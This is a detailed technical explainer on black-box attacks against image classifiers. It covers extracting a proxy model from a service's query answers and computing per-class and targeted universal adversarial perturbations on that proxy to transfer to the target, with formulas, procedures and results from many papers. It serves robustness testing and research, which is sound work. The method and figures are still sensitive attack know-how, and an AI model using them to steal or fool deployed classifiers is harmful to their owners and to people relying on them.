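# Universal adversarial perturbations trained on a proxy model and transferred to a black-box image classifier

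## What the test does and the terms it uses

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and assigns the image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "violin" or "traffic light". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixel values that makes the classifier assign a different class, although a person would notice little or nothing. Many methods, called per-image attacks, compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the class assigned to a large share of the images it is added to.

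A tester who wants to know whether such patterns exist for a particular classifier may not be able to see inside it. Companies often offer classifiers as online services, where the customer sends a picture and gets an answer back. The tester can still train a local model to imitate those answers, compute the patterns on it, and add them to pictures sent to the original classifier. The classifier under test is called the target, and the local model is called the proxy (or, in some papers, the surrogate or substitute). A query is one image sent to the target and the answer received.

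### Scores, gradients and weights

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A neural network passes the list through layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its input by stored numbers, the weights, which training has set. At the end stands one raw score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

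p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class with the highest probability is the top label. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph the scores 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The probabilities are then about 66%, 24% and 10%, so the top label is cat. If a slight change to the photograph shifted the cat and dog scores to 1.6 and 1.5, their probabilities would be about 47% and 43%. Dog would nearly be the top label, but someone who receives only labels would still see cat and learn almost nothing from the change.

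The gradient is a list of slopes. For each of the 150,528 pixel values it gives the rate at which some chosen output would rise or fall if that one value went up slightly. Attacks usually take the gradient of the loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. With the gradient in hand, a perturbation follows almost at once. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

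δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Each of these steps is tiny, but their effects on the loss add up. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the 150,528 absolute slopes.

Computing a gradient means working backwards through the layers and combining the slopes of each, which requires the weights and the architecture (the type, number and size of the layers). A tester who can only query the target could vary one pixel value at a time and see how the probabilities change, but estimating one gradient for one image this way takes about 150,000 queries. Researchers have found methods that need far fewer. Estimating the gradient is harder still if the target returns only labels, because most small changes to the image don't change the label. The tester has all of the proxy's weights and can compute its exact gradients without querying the target.

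### The budget, and two meanings of "per-class"

Let f(x) be the label that the target returns for an image x, g(x) the label that the proxy returns, and x + δ the image with the perturbation δ added. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. At ε = 10/255, a pixel value of 120 on the 0–255 scale can become anything from 110 to 130. Papers that rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 give the same budget as 0.039, so a reader comparing two results has to check the scale first. Some papers instead limit the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

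The fooling rate is the share of tested images for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). It compares the new label with the original one, even if the original was wrong. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, defines success by comparing the new label with the true one. The two measures agree when the tester starts only from images that the target classifies correctly.

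"Per-class" can mean two things. A class-wise perturbation δ_c belongs to the images of one class c and should stop the classifier from recognising them as that class:

f(x + δ_c) ≠ f(x) for most images x of class c, with ‖δ_c‖∞ ≤ ε

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) gives this definition and uses ε = 10/255 on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In one of its examples, the pattern for "violin" caused a violin to be classified as a flute, but any label other than "violin" would have counted as success. A targeted universal perturbation instead pushes images of every class towards one chosen class t, so that f(x + δ) = t for most x. This requirement is stricter because only one label counts as success, so a 40% success rate means something different for each type of perturbation.

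A single pattern for all images affects some classes more than others, which is one reason to compute a separate pattern for each class. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed a single pattern, with a budget of 8/255, for a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. It lowered accuracy in general but not for birds. With a separate pattern for each class, accuracy dropped to around 10% or lower in all ten. They had full access to the network, so the experiment did not test transfer.

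Benz and colleagues found that their class-wise patterns also worked very well on images of other classes. Confining the effect to chosen classes takes a different objective. For example, *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) designs a single pattern to cause errors on a chosen group of classes and have limited influence on the rest.

Anyone using δ_c has to know which class an image belongs to. Benz and colleagues conclude that class-wise perturbations cannot serve as a practical attack, because the true class is unknown when the classifier is in use. Gupta and colleagues accept this limitation but note that an attacker can choose a class to suppress and add its pattern to every image, regardless of the image's class. The limitation seems to matter little in a robustness test, where the tester has labelled images, but more when a pattern must act on unlabelled images, such as everything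 that passes through one camera.

### How much the target gives away

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it beyond what ordinary use reveals. Grey-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Suya and colleagues divide black-box access into several grades, roughly as follows.

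- No queries. The tester gets no feedback before sending the final images, and must find or build a proxy without the target's help.
- Labels only. Each query returns the top label and nothing more. Papers call this hard-label or decision-based access.
- Some probabilities. Each query returns the confidence scores of the few most likely classes.
- All probabilities. Each query returns the score of every class.

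Commercial services tend to offer access somewhere between full scores and labels alone. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) listed image-recognition services from three large companies, and all three returned a label with a confidence score for general labelling. Yet Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for partial scores. They built a better one that used the probability of the top class and up to 100,000 queries per attack, but an existing attack that used labels alone still beat it most of the time. Published methods do not always make good use of extra information, even though in principle it can only help, and a test result at one grade of access is a poor guide to results at the next.

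### The chain in four steps

1. The tester sends images to f and records the answers.
2. The tester trains g on those images, with the recorded answers as the labels to learn. This step is extraction, and its usual measure is fidelity, the share of test images on which g(x) = f(x).
3. For each class c, the tester uses the gradients of g to compute one pattern δ_c, within the budget, that changes g's label on most images of that class.
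4. The tester adds δ_c to new images of class c, sends them to f and counts the changed labels.

The last step succeeds if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it affects the target although it was computed on another model. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, describes much the same procedure for perturbations in general. Its entry *Create Proxy AI Model* lists three ways to get a proxy: training one on representative data, replicating the target from its answers (the only one of the three that is extraction), or taking a ready-made model. Another entry, *Black-Box Transfer*, states that a perturbation should transfer if the proxies are "close enough" to the target, but doesn't give a figure for how close they must be.

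Fidelity does not guarantee transfer, because a proxy could agree with the target on every ordinary image and still have different gradients. A pattern computed on that proxy might then have no effect on the target. One possible cause is architecture mismatch, a difference between proxy and target in model family, depth or size, which the tester usually cannot rule out without seeing the target's architecture. The target may also be an adversarially trained model, one whose owner included perturbed images in the training so that it would resist them.

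Researchers have measured each step of this test, but no published experiment appears to combine them all with per-class perturbations. Under label-only access, the survey by Suya and colleagues lists one work on universal perturbations and, as a separate line of research, four that train a proxy on synthetic images. Both lines go back to papers that first appeared in 2016.

### A proxy trained on the target's answers

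In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues demonstrated what they describe as the first practical attack on a remotely hosted network whose internals and training data the attacker does not know. Their main target was hosted by MetaMind, a company that automatically trained networks on data its customers uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later received access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. The service did not reveal the classifier's architecture or weights, and it returned a label for each query.

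They first trained a proxy on 150 digits that the target had not trained on. To get more training images, they altered the ones they had, using the proxy's gradients to choose the changes, and had the target label the results. After six rounds, the proxy classified 81.20% of the remaining test digits correctly. They then used the proxy to perturb each of the 10,000 test digits with the fast gradient sign method and sent the results to MetaMind, where the target misclassified 84.24% of them.

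The budget for that figure was ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 of 255 grey levels. Black-and-white digits stay legible under such a change, but it is almost eight times the 10/255 common for photographs. A report that presents both kinds of result together should note this difference.

A second proxy's training set began with 100 digits that the researchers drew by hand on a laptop trackpad, and grew to 6,400 labelled images. The proxy reached only 67.00% accuracy, but its perturbations still caused errors on 78.72% of the digits. Similarly, against a locally trained target for 43 kinds of traffic sign, perturbations from the least accurate of three proxies transferred as well as those from the other two or better. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a proxy's accuracy is not strongly correlated with how well its perturbations transfer. They also reported that the proxy's architecture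 had limited impact, which seems an understatement given their own figures. Across nine proxy architectures at ε = 0.4, transfer ranged from 43% to 76%, and was highest for the proxy with the same architecture as the target.

The paper's most quoted numbers come from two further targets, digit classifiers that the researchers trained on a public dataset through their own accounts with Amazon's and Google's services. With 800 queries and a very simple proxy (logistic regression, which has no hidden layers), they raised the error rates on test digits from about 8% to 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes Google's service of this kind from its ready-made image classifier, which had learned from large amounts of the company's own data. Success against a model trained through the service does not show that 800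 queries would be enough against the ready-made classifier.

Papernot and colleagues assumed that an attacker sees only labels when training the proxy, and they discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service returned. NIST's description of their queries as score-based is therefore misleading. Their experiment shows that labels were enough for extraction and transfer on small images, but each perturbation was made for a single image.

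### One pattern for many images and several networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, instead had full access to the networks and did not query a hidden target. They used six networks for ImageNet photographs, none newer than 2015. For each network, they built a single pattern by going through 10,000 training images, about ten per class. Whenever the pattern failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest change to the pattern that would do so, then cut the total back to the budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale.

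They tested the finished patterns on 50,000 images not used to compute them. The fooling rate ranged from 77.8% for the network VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. A pattern computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of labels on the network GoogLeNet. On the network CaffeNet, the universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while random patterns of equal ℓ2 length changed 10%.

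The researchers explain geometrically why one pattern can change the labels of many images. Each image has a shortest direction across the boundary to another label. If these directions were unrelated across images, no single pattern could work much better than noise. The researchers collected the directions for many images and found that a small number of shared ones accounted for most of them. A random pattern made only from the 100 most important directions changed nearly 38% of labels on other images, without further optimisation.

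Adding a pattern computed on one network to images for another gave a fooling rate between 39.2% and 74.0%, depending on the pair. Patterns from VGG-19 reached at least 53% on each of the other five networks, while those from GoogLeNet stayed below 47%. So the tester's choice of network for computing the pattern matters a good deal, even if every candidate is itself easy to attack. All six networks were trained on the same public dataset, and none was trained on another's answers. An extracted proxy, by contrast, is trained on the target's answers, but usually without the target's training images. The percentages are therefore a reference point for step four of the chain, but cannot be used to predict its outcome.

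The researchers let the optimisation determine the new label. GoogLeNet then assigned a few dominant labels to images from many different classes. The researchers suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Papernot and colleagues had seen something similar with digits, most of which were classified as 4s and 8s at larger perturbation budgets. A pattern computed only to change labels can thus behave much like a targeted one, even though nobody chose a target class.

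## Training a proxy from the target's answers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had each network's weights, but a tester who has only the target's answers must first train a proxy. The proxy is trained with ordinary supervised learning, except that the target provides the labels, including any incorrect ones, and each label requires a query.

### Images, answers and loss

Training adjusts the proxy's weights to lower a loss, which here measures how far its outputs are from the target's answers to the n query images x₁ to xₙ. When the target returns only labels, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

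L = −(1/n) Σ_k log p_y(x_k), with y = f(x_k)

Here p_y(x_k) is the probability that the proxy gives to the label the target returned. When the target returns the probability q_i of every class, the proxy can learn from all of them. A common loss in that case is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the proxy's probabilities p_i equal the target's:

L = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_i q_i(x_k) · log( q_i(x_k) / p_i(x_k) )

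Suppose the target gives a photograph 66% for cat, 24% for dog and 10% for fox. One proxy reproduces these numbers exactly, while another gives 66% for cat, 10% for dog and 24% for fox. If only the target's label is used, both proxies have a loss of 0.42, because the loss depends only on the cat probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero for the first proxy and 0.12 for the second. This difference could matter when the tester computes perturbations, because the smallest perturbation that changes the label from "cat" probably changes it to "fox" on the second proxy but to "dog" on the target.

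Training on the target's probabilities usually produces a better proxy than training on its labels. *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. With 5,000 queries, the proxy reached 81.5% accuracy from labels and 88.8% from probabilities. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on CIFAR-10, with 67.0% from labels and 75.9% from probabilities. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same attack did slightly better with labels (34.2% against 31.4%).

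### Where the query images come from

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) surveys 47 papers on extraction from image classifiers and sorts them by the images used to query the target. "Original" images come from the same distribution as the target's training images. "Problem-domain" images show the same kinds of object but come from elsewhere, and "non-problem-domain" images are unrelated to the task. "Data-free" attacks train the proxy without any real images.

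Papernot and colleagues started with a small set of suitable digit images and generated more from them. Knockoff Nets (Orekondy and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for suitable images. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method draws queries from a large pool of public pictures and uses reinforcement learning to select the useful ones. It is still a standard baseline. Data-free methods went further and trained a second network to generate the queries, often using millions of them.

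According to the survey, researchers have studied problem-domain images least, although these may be the most practical choice. A tester who knows that the target classifies vehicles can easily collect pictures of vehicles.

### Fidelity by budget and data source

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, compared these choices under common conditions. They trained three targets on CIFAR-10, each of which returned only labels:

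- SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million weights and an accuracy of 91.76%.
- ResNet-34, with about 21 million weights, trained from scratch to 93.61%.
- A second ResNet-34 that started from weights already fitted to ImageNet (a shortcut called transfer learning) and reached 97.14%.

The researchers attacked each target with 180 configurations, combining three proxy architectures, three sources of query images, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing the queries. They trained the SimpleNet proxies from scratch and started the ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 proxies from ImageNet weights. The query images were original images from CIFAR-10, problem-domain images from CINIC-10 (a larger collection with the same ten classes), or artificial images generated with Stable Diffusion. The researchers measured fidelity on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

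The table gives the fidelity, in per cent, against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with randomly chosen queries.

| Query images | Proxy | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimpleNet | 51.0 | 73.6 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 82.5 | 88.5 | 91.0 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 93.5 |
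| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | 41.6 | 63.9 | 71.9 | 79.9 | 86.0 |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-18 | 71.5 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34 | 73.2 | 81.6 | 85.5 | 88.8 | 90.3 |
| Artificial | SimpleNet | 24.6 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 54.8 | 68.3 |
| Artificial | ResNet-18 | 66.3 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 76.2 | 77.3 |
| Artificial | ResNet-34 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 74.9 | 75.8 | 77.4 |

For training the ResNet-18 proxy, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images were about as useful as 5,000 CINIC-10 images and more useful than 45,000 artificial ones. A tester who can get even a few images similar to the target's training data should therefore start with them.

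A proxy's fidelity can differ from its accuracy, which measures agreement with the true labels. A ResNet-34 proxy of the SimpleNet target reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with the target's 91.8%, but its fidelity was only 92.0% because it correctly labeled many images that the target got wrong.

Proxies generally struggle to learn a target's mistakes. In tests by Oliynyk and colleagues, proxies with the target's architecture and 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries matched 95% to 98% of the target's correct answers but only 21% to 51% of its wrong ones. A target that makes fewer mistakes is therefore easier to copy. The researchers describe the target's accuracy as a limit on fidelity. Fidelity does usually stay below that limit, but the ResNet-34 proxy just mentioned exceeded it by 0.2 points.

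Measuring fidelity requires images that the proxy has not trained on, and each one requires another query. The result also depends on where these images come from. With 45,000 artificial images, a ResNet-18 proxy agreed with the ResNet-34 trained from scratch on 92.9% of held-out artificial images, but on only 77.3% of CIFAR-10 test images. With CINIC-10 images, agreement was instead lower on the held-out images, at 77.9%, than on CIFAR-10, at 89.6%. A tester who holds back part of an easy query set will therefore overrate the proxy. It is better to measure fidelity on the kind of image that will carry the perturbation, even if only a few hundred are available.

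The same measurement also helps decide when to stop querying. With CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-18 proxy gained six points between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, but only one between 20,000 and 45,000. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve of fidelity against queries, because a final score can hide whether a method saved ten queries or millions. The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues notes that papers often report only their maximum query budget, although the proxy may have stopped improving long before. Published budgets are therefore a poor guide to how many queries a test needs.

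### Fitting the proxy to the data

Oliynyk and colleagues propose choosing a proxy architecture that suits the amount and complexity of the query data. One way to check a candidate is to train it on the original task with true labels and see how well it performs. Most earlier studies concluded that a proxy should be at least as complex as its target. Oliynyk and colleagues reject that comparison because the target may be larger than its task requires, and because the proxy is trained only on images and labels, without information about the target's architecture.

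Copying the target's architecture sometimes produced the worst proxy. Against the SimpleNet target with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, a SimpleNet proxy reached a fidelity of 50.4%, compared with 80.0% for a ResNet-34 and 81.3% for a ResNet-18. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the smaller ResNet-18 proxy scored almost four points higher than the ResNet-34 proxy at 1,000 queries, and the ResNet-34 proxy caught up only at 20,000. The ResNet-18 also did better against all three targets with 1,000 or 5,000 artificial images, which the researchers consider simpler than CIFAR-10. With the harder CINIC-10 images, the ResNet-34 did better in 11 of 15 comparisons.

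These results fit the proposed rule, but they support it less strongly than they appear to. SimpleNet was the only proxy trained from scratch, so its poor performance at small budgets may be due as much to the lack of ImageNet pre-training as to its architecture. The two ResNets were both pre-trained, which makes them easier to compare, and the gap between them was usually under three points. A standard pre-trained network of moderate size is therefore probably good enough for a tester, whose effort is better spent on the images.

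The target's training history can matter too. With 45,000 artificial images, SimpleNet proxies reached 68.3% fidelity against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, but only 51.0% against the one that started from ImageNet weights. Oliynyk and colleagues advise matching the target's training strategy, though a tester will often have to guess it.

*DeepTracer* provides a second comparison of data and architecture. It studies watermarks, hidden behaviours that let an owner recognise a stolen copy of a model, and the researchers ran many extractions to see whether the watermark survived. The target was a small seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 85.7% accuracy, and the attack was Knockoff Nets with access to the target's output probabilities. The reported accuracies measure how well each proxy did the task, and only indirectly how well it copied the target.

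The proxy's architecture hardly mattered when the queries were CIFAR-10 images. Yang and colleagues tried five architectures, from the eight-layer AlexNet to the 161-layer DenseNet, and all the proxies were between 81.2% and 83.5% accurate. They then gave the proxy the same architecture as the target and varied the query images. Accuracy was 81.4% with Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), 80.1% with CIFAR-100, 75.8% with NICO (another photograph collection) and 31.9% with Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing).

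The researchers conclude that query data have a greater effect than architecture. Their figures also suggest that architecture matters more when the query images fit badly. Changing the proxy to a ResNet-18 lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 65.6% with NICO images, but by only 2.3 points with CIFAR-10 images. These results concern how well a proxy learns the task, not how well its perturbations transfer.

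### Selecting and generating queries

Active learning aims to query the target with the most informative images. The tester queries a random starting set, trains a first proxy on the answers and uses it to choose the next images. Oliynyk and colleagues combined two selection criteria. The first selects images that a tiny perturbation would push across one of the proxy's class boundaries, where the target's answer is most informative. The second picks a varied subset of these, so that the tester doesn't use queries on near-duplicates. After each round, the tester retrains the proxy from scratch on all the answers so far.

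The researchers tested active learning with artificial images and a ResNet-18 proxy. At 10,000 queries, it raised fidelity by 3.3 to 5.2 points, to between 75.6% and 78.6% depending on the target. Against both ResNet-34 targets, 10,000 selected images gave higher fidelity than the full set of 45,000. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 3.1. The researchers suspect the first proxy was too weak to rank images well when trained with so few queries. Adding perturbed copies of images, which is similar to an idea from Papernot and colleagues, helped less reliably. At 10,000 queries, it lowered fidelity against two of the three targets.

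The artificial images are useful to a tester who has no suitable photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues generated them with Stable Diffusion from short prompts such as "swan photo" or "sailboat photo" and reached about 79% accuracy and fidelity with 45,000 queries. The best earlier label-only attack they list that used no real images reached 88% accuracy but needed 8 million queries. Their own method is not strictly data-free, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge number of real pictures.

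Shi and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by training the proxy before querying the target. For each dataset, they generated 200,000 images with prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and labeled each image with that name. They then sent a small selection to the target, once each, and continued training the proxy on its answers. With only labels from the target, 5,000 queries gave the 81.5% on CIFAR-10 mentioned above. For ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, 1,000 queries gave 70.0%, and for ten classes of bird, 30 queries gave 73.6%. CIFAR-100 needed 150,000 queries for 60.5%.

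These numbers are striking, but they are weak evidence about extraction. On CIFAR-10 the proxy had 80.6% accuracy before the first query, and the next 5,000 answers added only about one point. Thirty queries, or three per class, can hardly reveal much about a target's particular boundaries. Most of the proxy's skill evidently came from the image generator. The main results are accuracies, which don't distinguish what the proxy learned about the target from what it learned about the task. Measuring fidelity before and after querying would have shown how much it learned about the target.

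### Whether high fidelity brings the right gradients

High fidelity does not guarantee suitable gradients. Oliynyk and colleagues tested whether perturbations from some of their proxies transferred, and only 0% to 16% did. They used DeepFool, a per-image attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the proxy's boundary, so a perturbation fails if the target's boundary is even slightly further away. The researchers suspect that the changes were too small. Their result therefore provides little evidence of how well a class-wise perturbation with a budget of 10/255 would transfer.

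Published figures on transfer and fidelity are useful mainly for comparisons within a single study, and can't be plotted together across studies. In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues found 12 extraction papers that measured transfer. These papers used different attacks, with maximum perturbations from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger perturbations generally transfer more easily.

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, compared proxies extracted from spiking and ordinary networks. Units in a spiking network exchange brief pulses over time instead of continuous values. The version they tested turns each pixel into random pulses, so the same image can receive different labels on repeated queries. They used four label-only attacks on three datasets, with up to 102,400 queries each. In 10 of the 12 combinations of attack and dataset, fidelity on test images was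 no more than two points lower for the spiking network. But perturbations aimed at a chosen class transferred to the spiking network 54% less often on average.

Perturbations trained on proxies with similar fidelity thus transferred at very different rates. The main cause seems to have been noise in the target's answers. When the tester sent each image five times and kept the most frequent label, targeted transfer on the handwritten digits of MNIST rose to the level of the ordinary network. The perturbations were per-image and large (64/255), and most targets are not random in this way, but the experiment shows that a test-set score can miss a difference that matters for the attack. Agreement on random noise images did reveal the difference, as it was 38% lower for the spiking network. A tester can check whether a target's answers vary by sending a few images twice. If they do, even a perfect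 proxy could not reach 100% fidelity.

A more general reason for doubt is that many different proxies can fit the same answers. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied this with tables of census data, medical images and text. They extracted one proxy per dataset and attack, then made thousands of variants by randomly switching off 1% to 10% of its units. Two of their measures are easy to confuse:

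- Discrepancy is the share of test images on which the most deviant variant disagrees with the original proxy.
- Ambiguity is the share of test images on which at least one variant disagrees with it.

The clearest case was a classifier for chest X-rays, where target and proxy were both ResNet-50 networks. Fidelity stayed close to 96% for all the variants, and discrepancy stayed below 4.4%. But with Knockoff Nets, ambiguity rose from 30% to 72% as the researchers switched off more units. Each variant disagreed with the original proxy on a small share of the images, but these images differed between variants, so most X-rays received a different label from at least one variant.

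The 72% figure counts an image as ambiguous if any one of 5,000 variants gives it another label, so it doesn't measure how often a particular proxy is wrong. The variants are also closely related to one proxy, and Baltz and colleagues expect that training thousands of proxies independently, or using different architectures, would reveal more variety. They did not compare gradients, and they list adversarial transferability, robustness and calibration (whether confidence scores match actual error rates) among the open questions. If the target's answers leave so many labels undetermined, they probably leave the gradients undetermined too, but that is an inference from the paper's results.

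Shi and colleagues tracked accuracy and transfer for the same proxy. While it trained on generated images, before any queries to the target, its accuracy kept rising, but the success of its perturbations on the target rose for about five passes through the data and then declined. The researchers advise stopping early if transfer is the aim. A tester who keeps the most accurate version of the proxy may therefore discard one whose perturbations transfer better.

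Accuracy and transfer both rose with more queries, but transfer rose far more. Between 10,000 and 200,000 queries, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.2% to 87.8%, while the success rate of per-image perturbations rose from 68.8% to 99.3%. Stopping when accuracy levelled off would have missed most of the gain in transfer. The exact figures are uncertain, because the paper's main results give 70.8% for the same kind of attack with 150,000 labels and 98.7% with probabilities. If the main results are right, the choice between labels and probabilities affects transfer far more than its modest effect on accuracy would suggest.

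The most direct test is to compare the gradients themselves. *RobustBlack* (2024) does this for pairs of ImageNet classifiers. For each of 1,000 images, its authors computed the gradient of the loss on both models and took the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos = (∇L_g · ∇L_f) / (‖∇L_g‖ ‖∇L_f‖)

A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The gradients of adversarially trained targets were closer to those of adversarially trained proxies than to those of ordinary proxies, even across very different architectures and sizes. However, these proxies were ready-made models, not ones trained on the target's answers. None of the extraction studies above reports the same measurement for an extracted proxy. The measurement requires the target's weights, so a tester can't make it alone, but an owner who commissioned the test could.

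## Computing one perturbation for each class

Once the proxy is good enough, the tester can compute perturbations on it without querying the target. This requires the proxy's weights, a budget ε and, for most methods, a set of images of the class. The tester can reuse the images from the extraction step, which the target has already labelled. In nearly all the experiments below, researchers tested their patterns on the same network they had computed them on, so the results measure only the third step of the chain, not transfer to another network.

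### The objective and the update

Let x₁ to x_N be images of class c, and let L(x, c) = −log p_c(x) be the proxy's cross-entropy loss for that class. The class-wise perturbation is the pattern δ that solves

maximise (1/N) Σ_i L(x_i + δ, c), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

When the loss is high, another class usually scores higher than c. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) used this objective with images of all classes together. Benz and colleagues obtained their class-wise patterns by running the same kind of optimisation on each class separately.

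The usual way to solve it is projected gradient ascent:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Draw a random batch B of images of class c and add the current δ to each.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each image and take the average.
4. Move every value of δ by a small step η, up or down according to the sign of the average.
5. Set any value that has gone beyond −ε or ε back to that limit, and return to step 2.

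In one line, the update is

δ ← clip( δ + η · sign( (1/|B|) Σ_{x∈B} ∇L(x + δ, c) ), −ε, ε )

Averaging the slopes across images makes the pattern universal. Suppose that for one pixel value the slopes on three images are +0.4, +0.1 and −0.2. The average is +0.1, so the value goes up, even though the third image's slope alone would lower it. Over a large batch, directions that many images share add up, while those that help on only a few tend to cancel. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) derives the method this way from the standard per-image attack. It recommends drawing a new sample of images at every step because a pattern usually has to be trained on many images before it works on new ones.

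Using the sign of the gradient can make the attack much stronger. Shafahi and colleagues used ε = 8/255 to attack a CIFAR-10 network that had 95.2% accuracy before the attack. Steps along the plain gradient reduced its accuracy to 42.56%, while steps along the sign reduced it to 13.79%. Two other common optimisers did about as well as the sign. All the methods used the same step size, and the plain gradient is more sensitive to that choice, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

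They also compared their gradient method with the original procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which processes images one at a time. Both methods used the same 5,000 ImageNet images, ten passes and a perturbation budget of 10/255. The gradient method reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 70.9% to 22.5% in 953 seconds, while the original procedure reduced it to 36.0% in 6,076 seconds.

Cross-entropy has a drawback as an objective because it has no upper limit. For example, one pattern might drive the loss of one image to 60 and leave nine others at 0.1, while a second pattern raises all ten losses to 3, which means a probability of about 5% for class c. The first pattern has the higher average (6.09 against 3), although it changes only one label. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss of each image. With a cap of 9, the averages become 0.99 and 3, so the second pattern scores higher.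 On the ImageNet network Inception-V3, the capped loss produced stronger patterns.

Another remedy is to measure the lead of class c directly. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) computes class-wise perturbations by minimising the average of

log p_c(x + δ) − max_{j≠c} log p_j(x + δ)

This margin is the raw score of class c minus that of the highest-scoring other class, and it turns negative exactly when the label changes. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared several losses under equal conditions. Margin losses did consistently well, but a loss based on the cosine between the scores of the clean and the perturbed image gave the highest fooling rates overall. Training a second network to generate the pattern, instead of optimising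 it directly, made no significant difference.

A pattern can also fit one network too closely. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the model and the training images during optimisation, so that the pattern has to work on many versions of both. This seems well suited to an extracted proxy, which is only one of many networks that fit the target's outputs.

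### Choosing the new label

For a targeted universal perturbation, the tester draws images from all classes and lowers the loss for the chosen class t:

minimise (1/N) Σ_i L(x_i + δ, t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The update is the same, except that each step goes against the sign of the average gradient. Weng and colleagues define the targeted fooling rate as the share of perturbed images that the network assigns to t, excluding images that belong to t.

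Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, also tried a margin loss. In their version, an image stops contributing to the gradient once class t leads by a set amount, and the gradient comes only from the score of t. With "sea lion" as the chosen class and a budget of 10/255, this loss raised the targeted fooling rate on VGG-16 from 75.9% to 82.8%. The resulting perturbation changed the label of 93.5% of images, including those not classified as sea lions. On AlexNet, an older network, the margin loss lowered the targeted fooling rate from 55.4% to 49.4%, so a tester should probably try both losses on the proxy.

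### Sparing the other classes

Class-wise patterns also harm other classes, which is a drawback if a test asks whether an attacker could hide one kind of object without causing conspicuous errors elsewhere. CD-UAP, by Zhang and colleagues, therefore adds a second term to the objective. Let S be the group of chosen classes and y the network's label for the clean image:

minimise a · mean_{x∈S} max(0, z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) + b · mean_{x∉S} L(x + δ, y)

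The first term reduces the correct label's lead over other labels on images of the chosen classes and drops to zero once that lead is gone. The second term is the ordinary training loss on all other images, which keeps their predicted labels unchanged. Half of every batch comes from the chosen classes and half from the rest.

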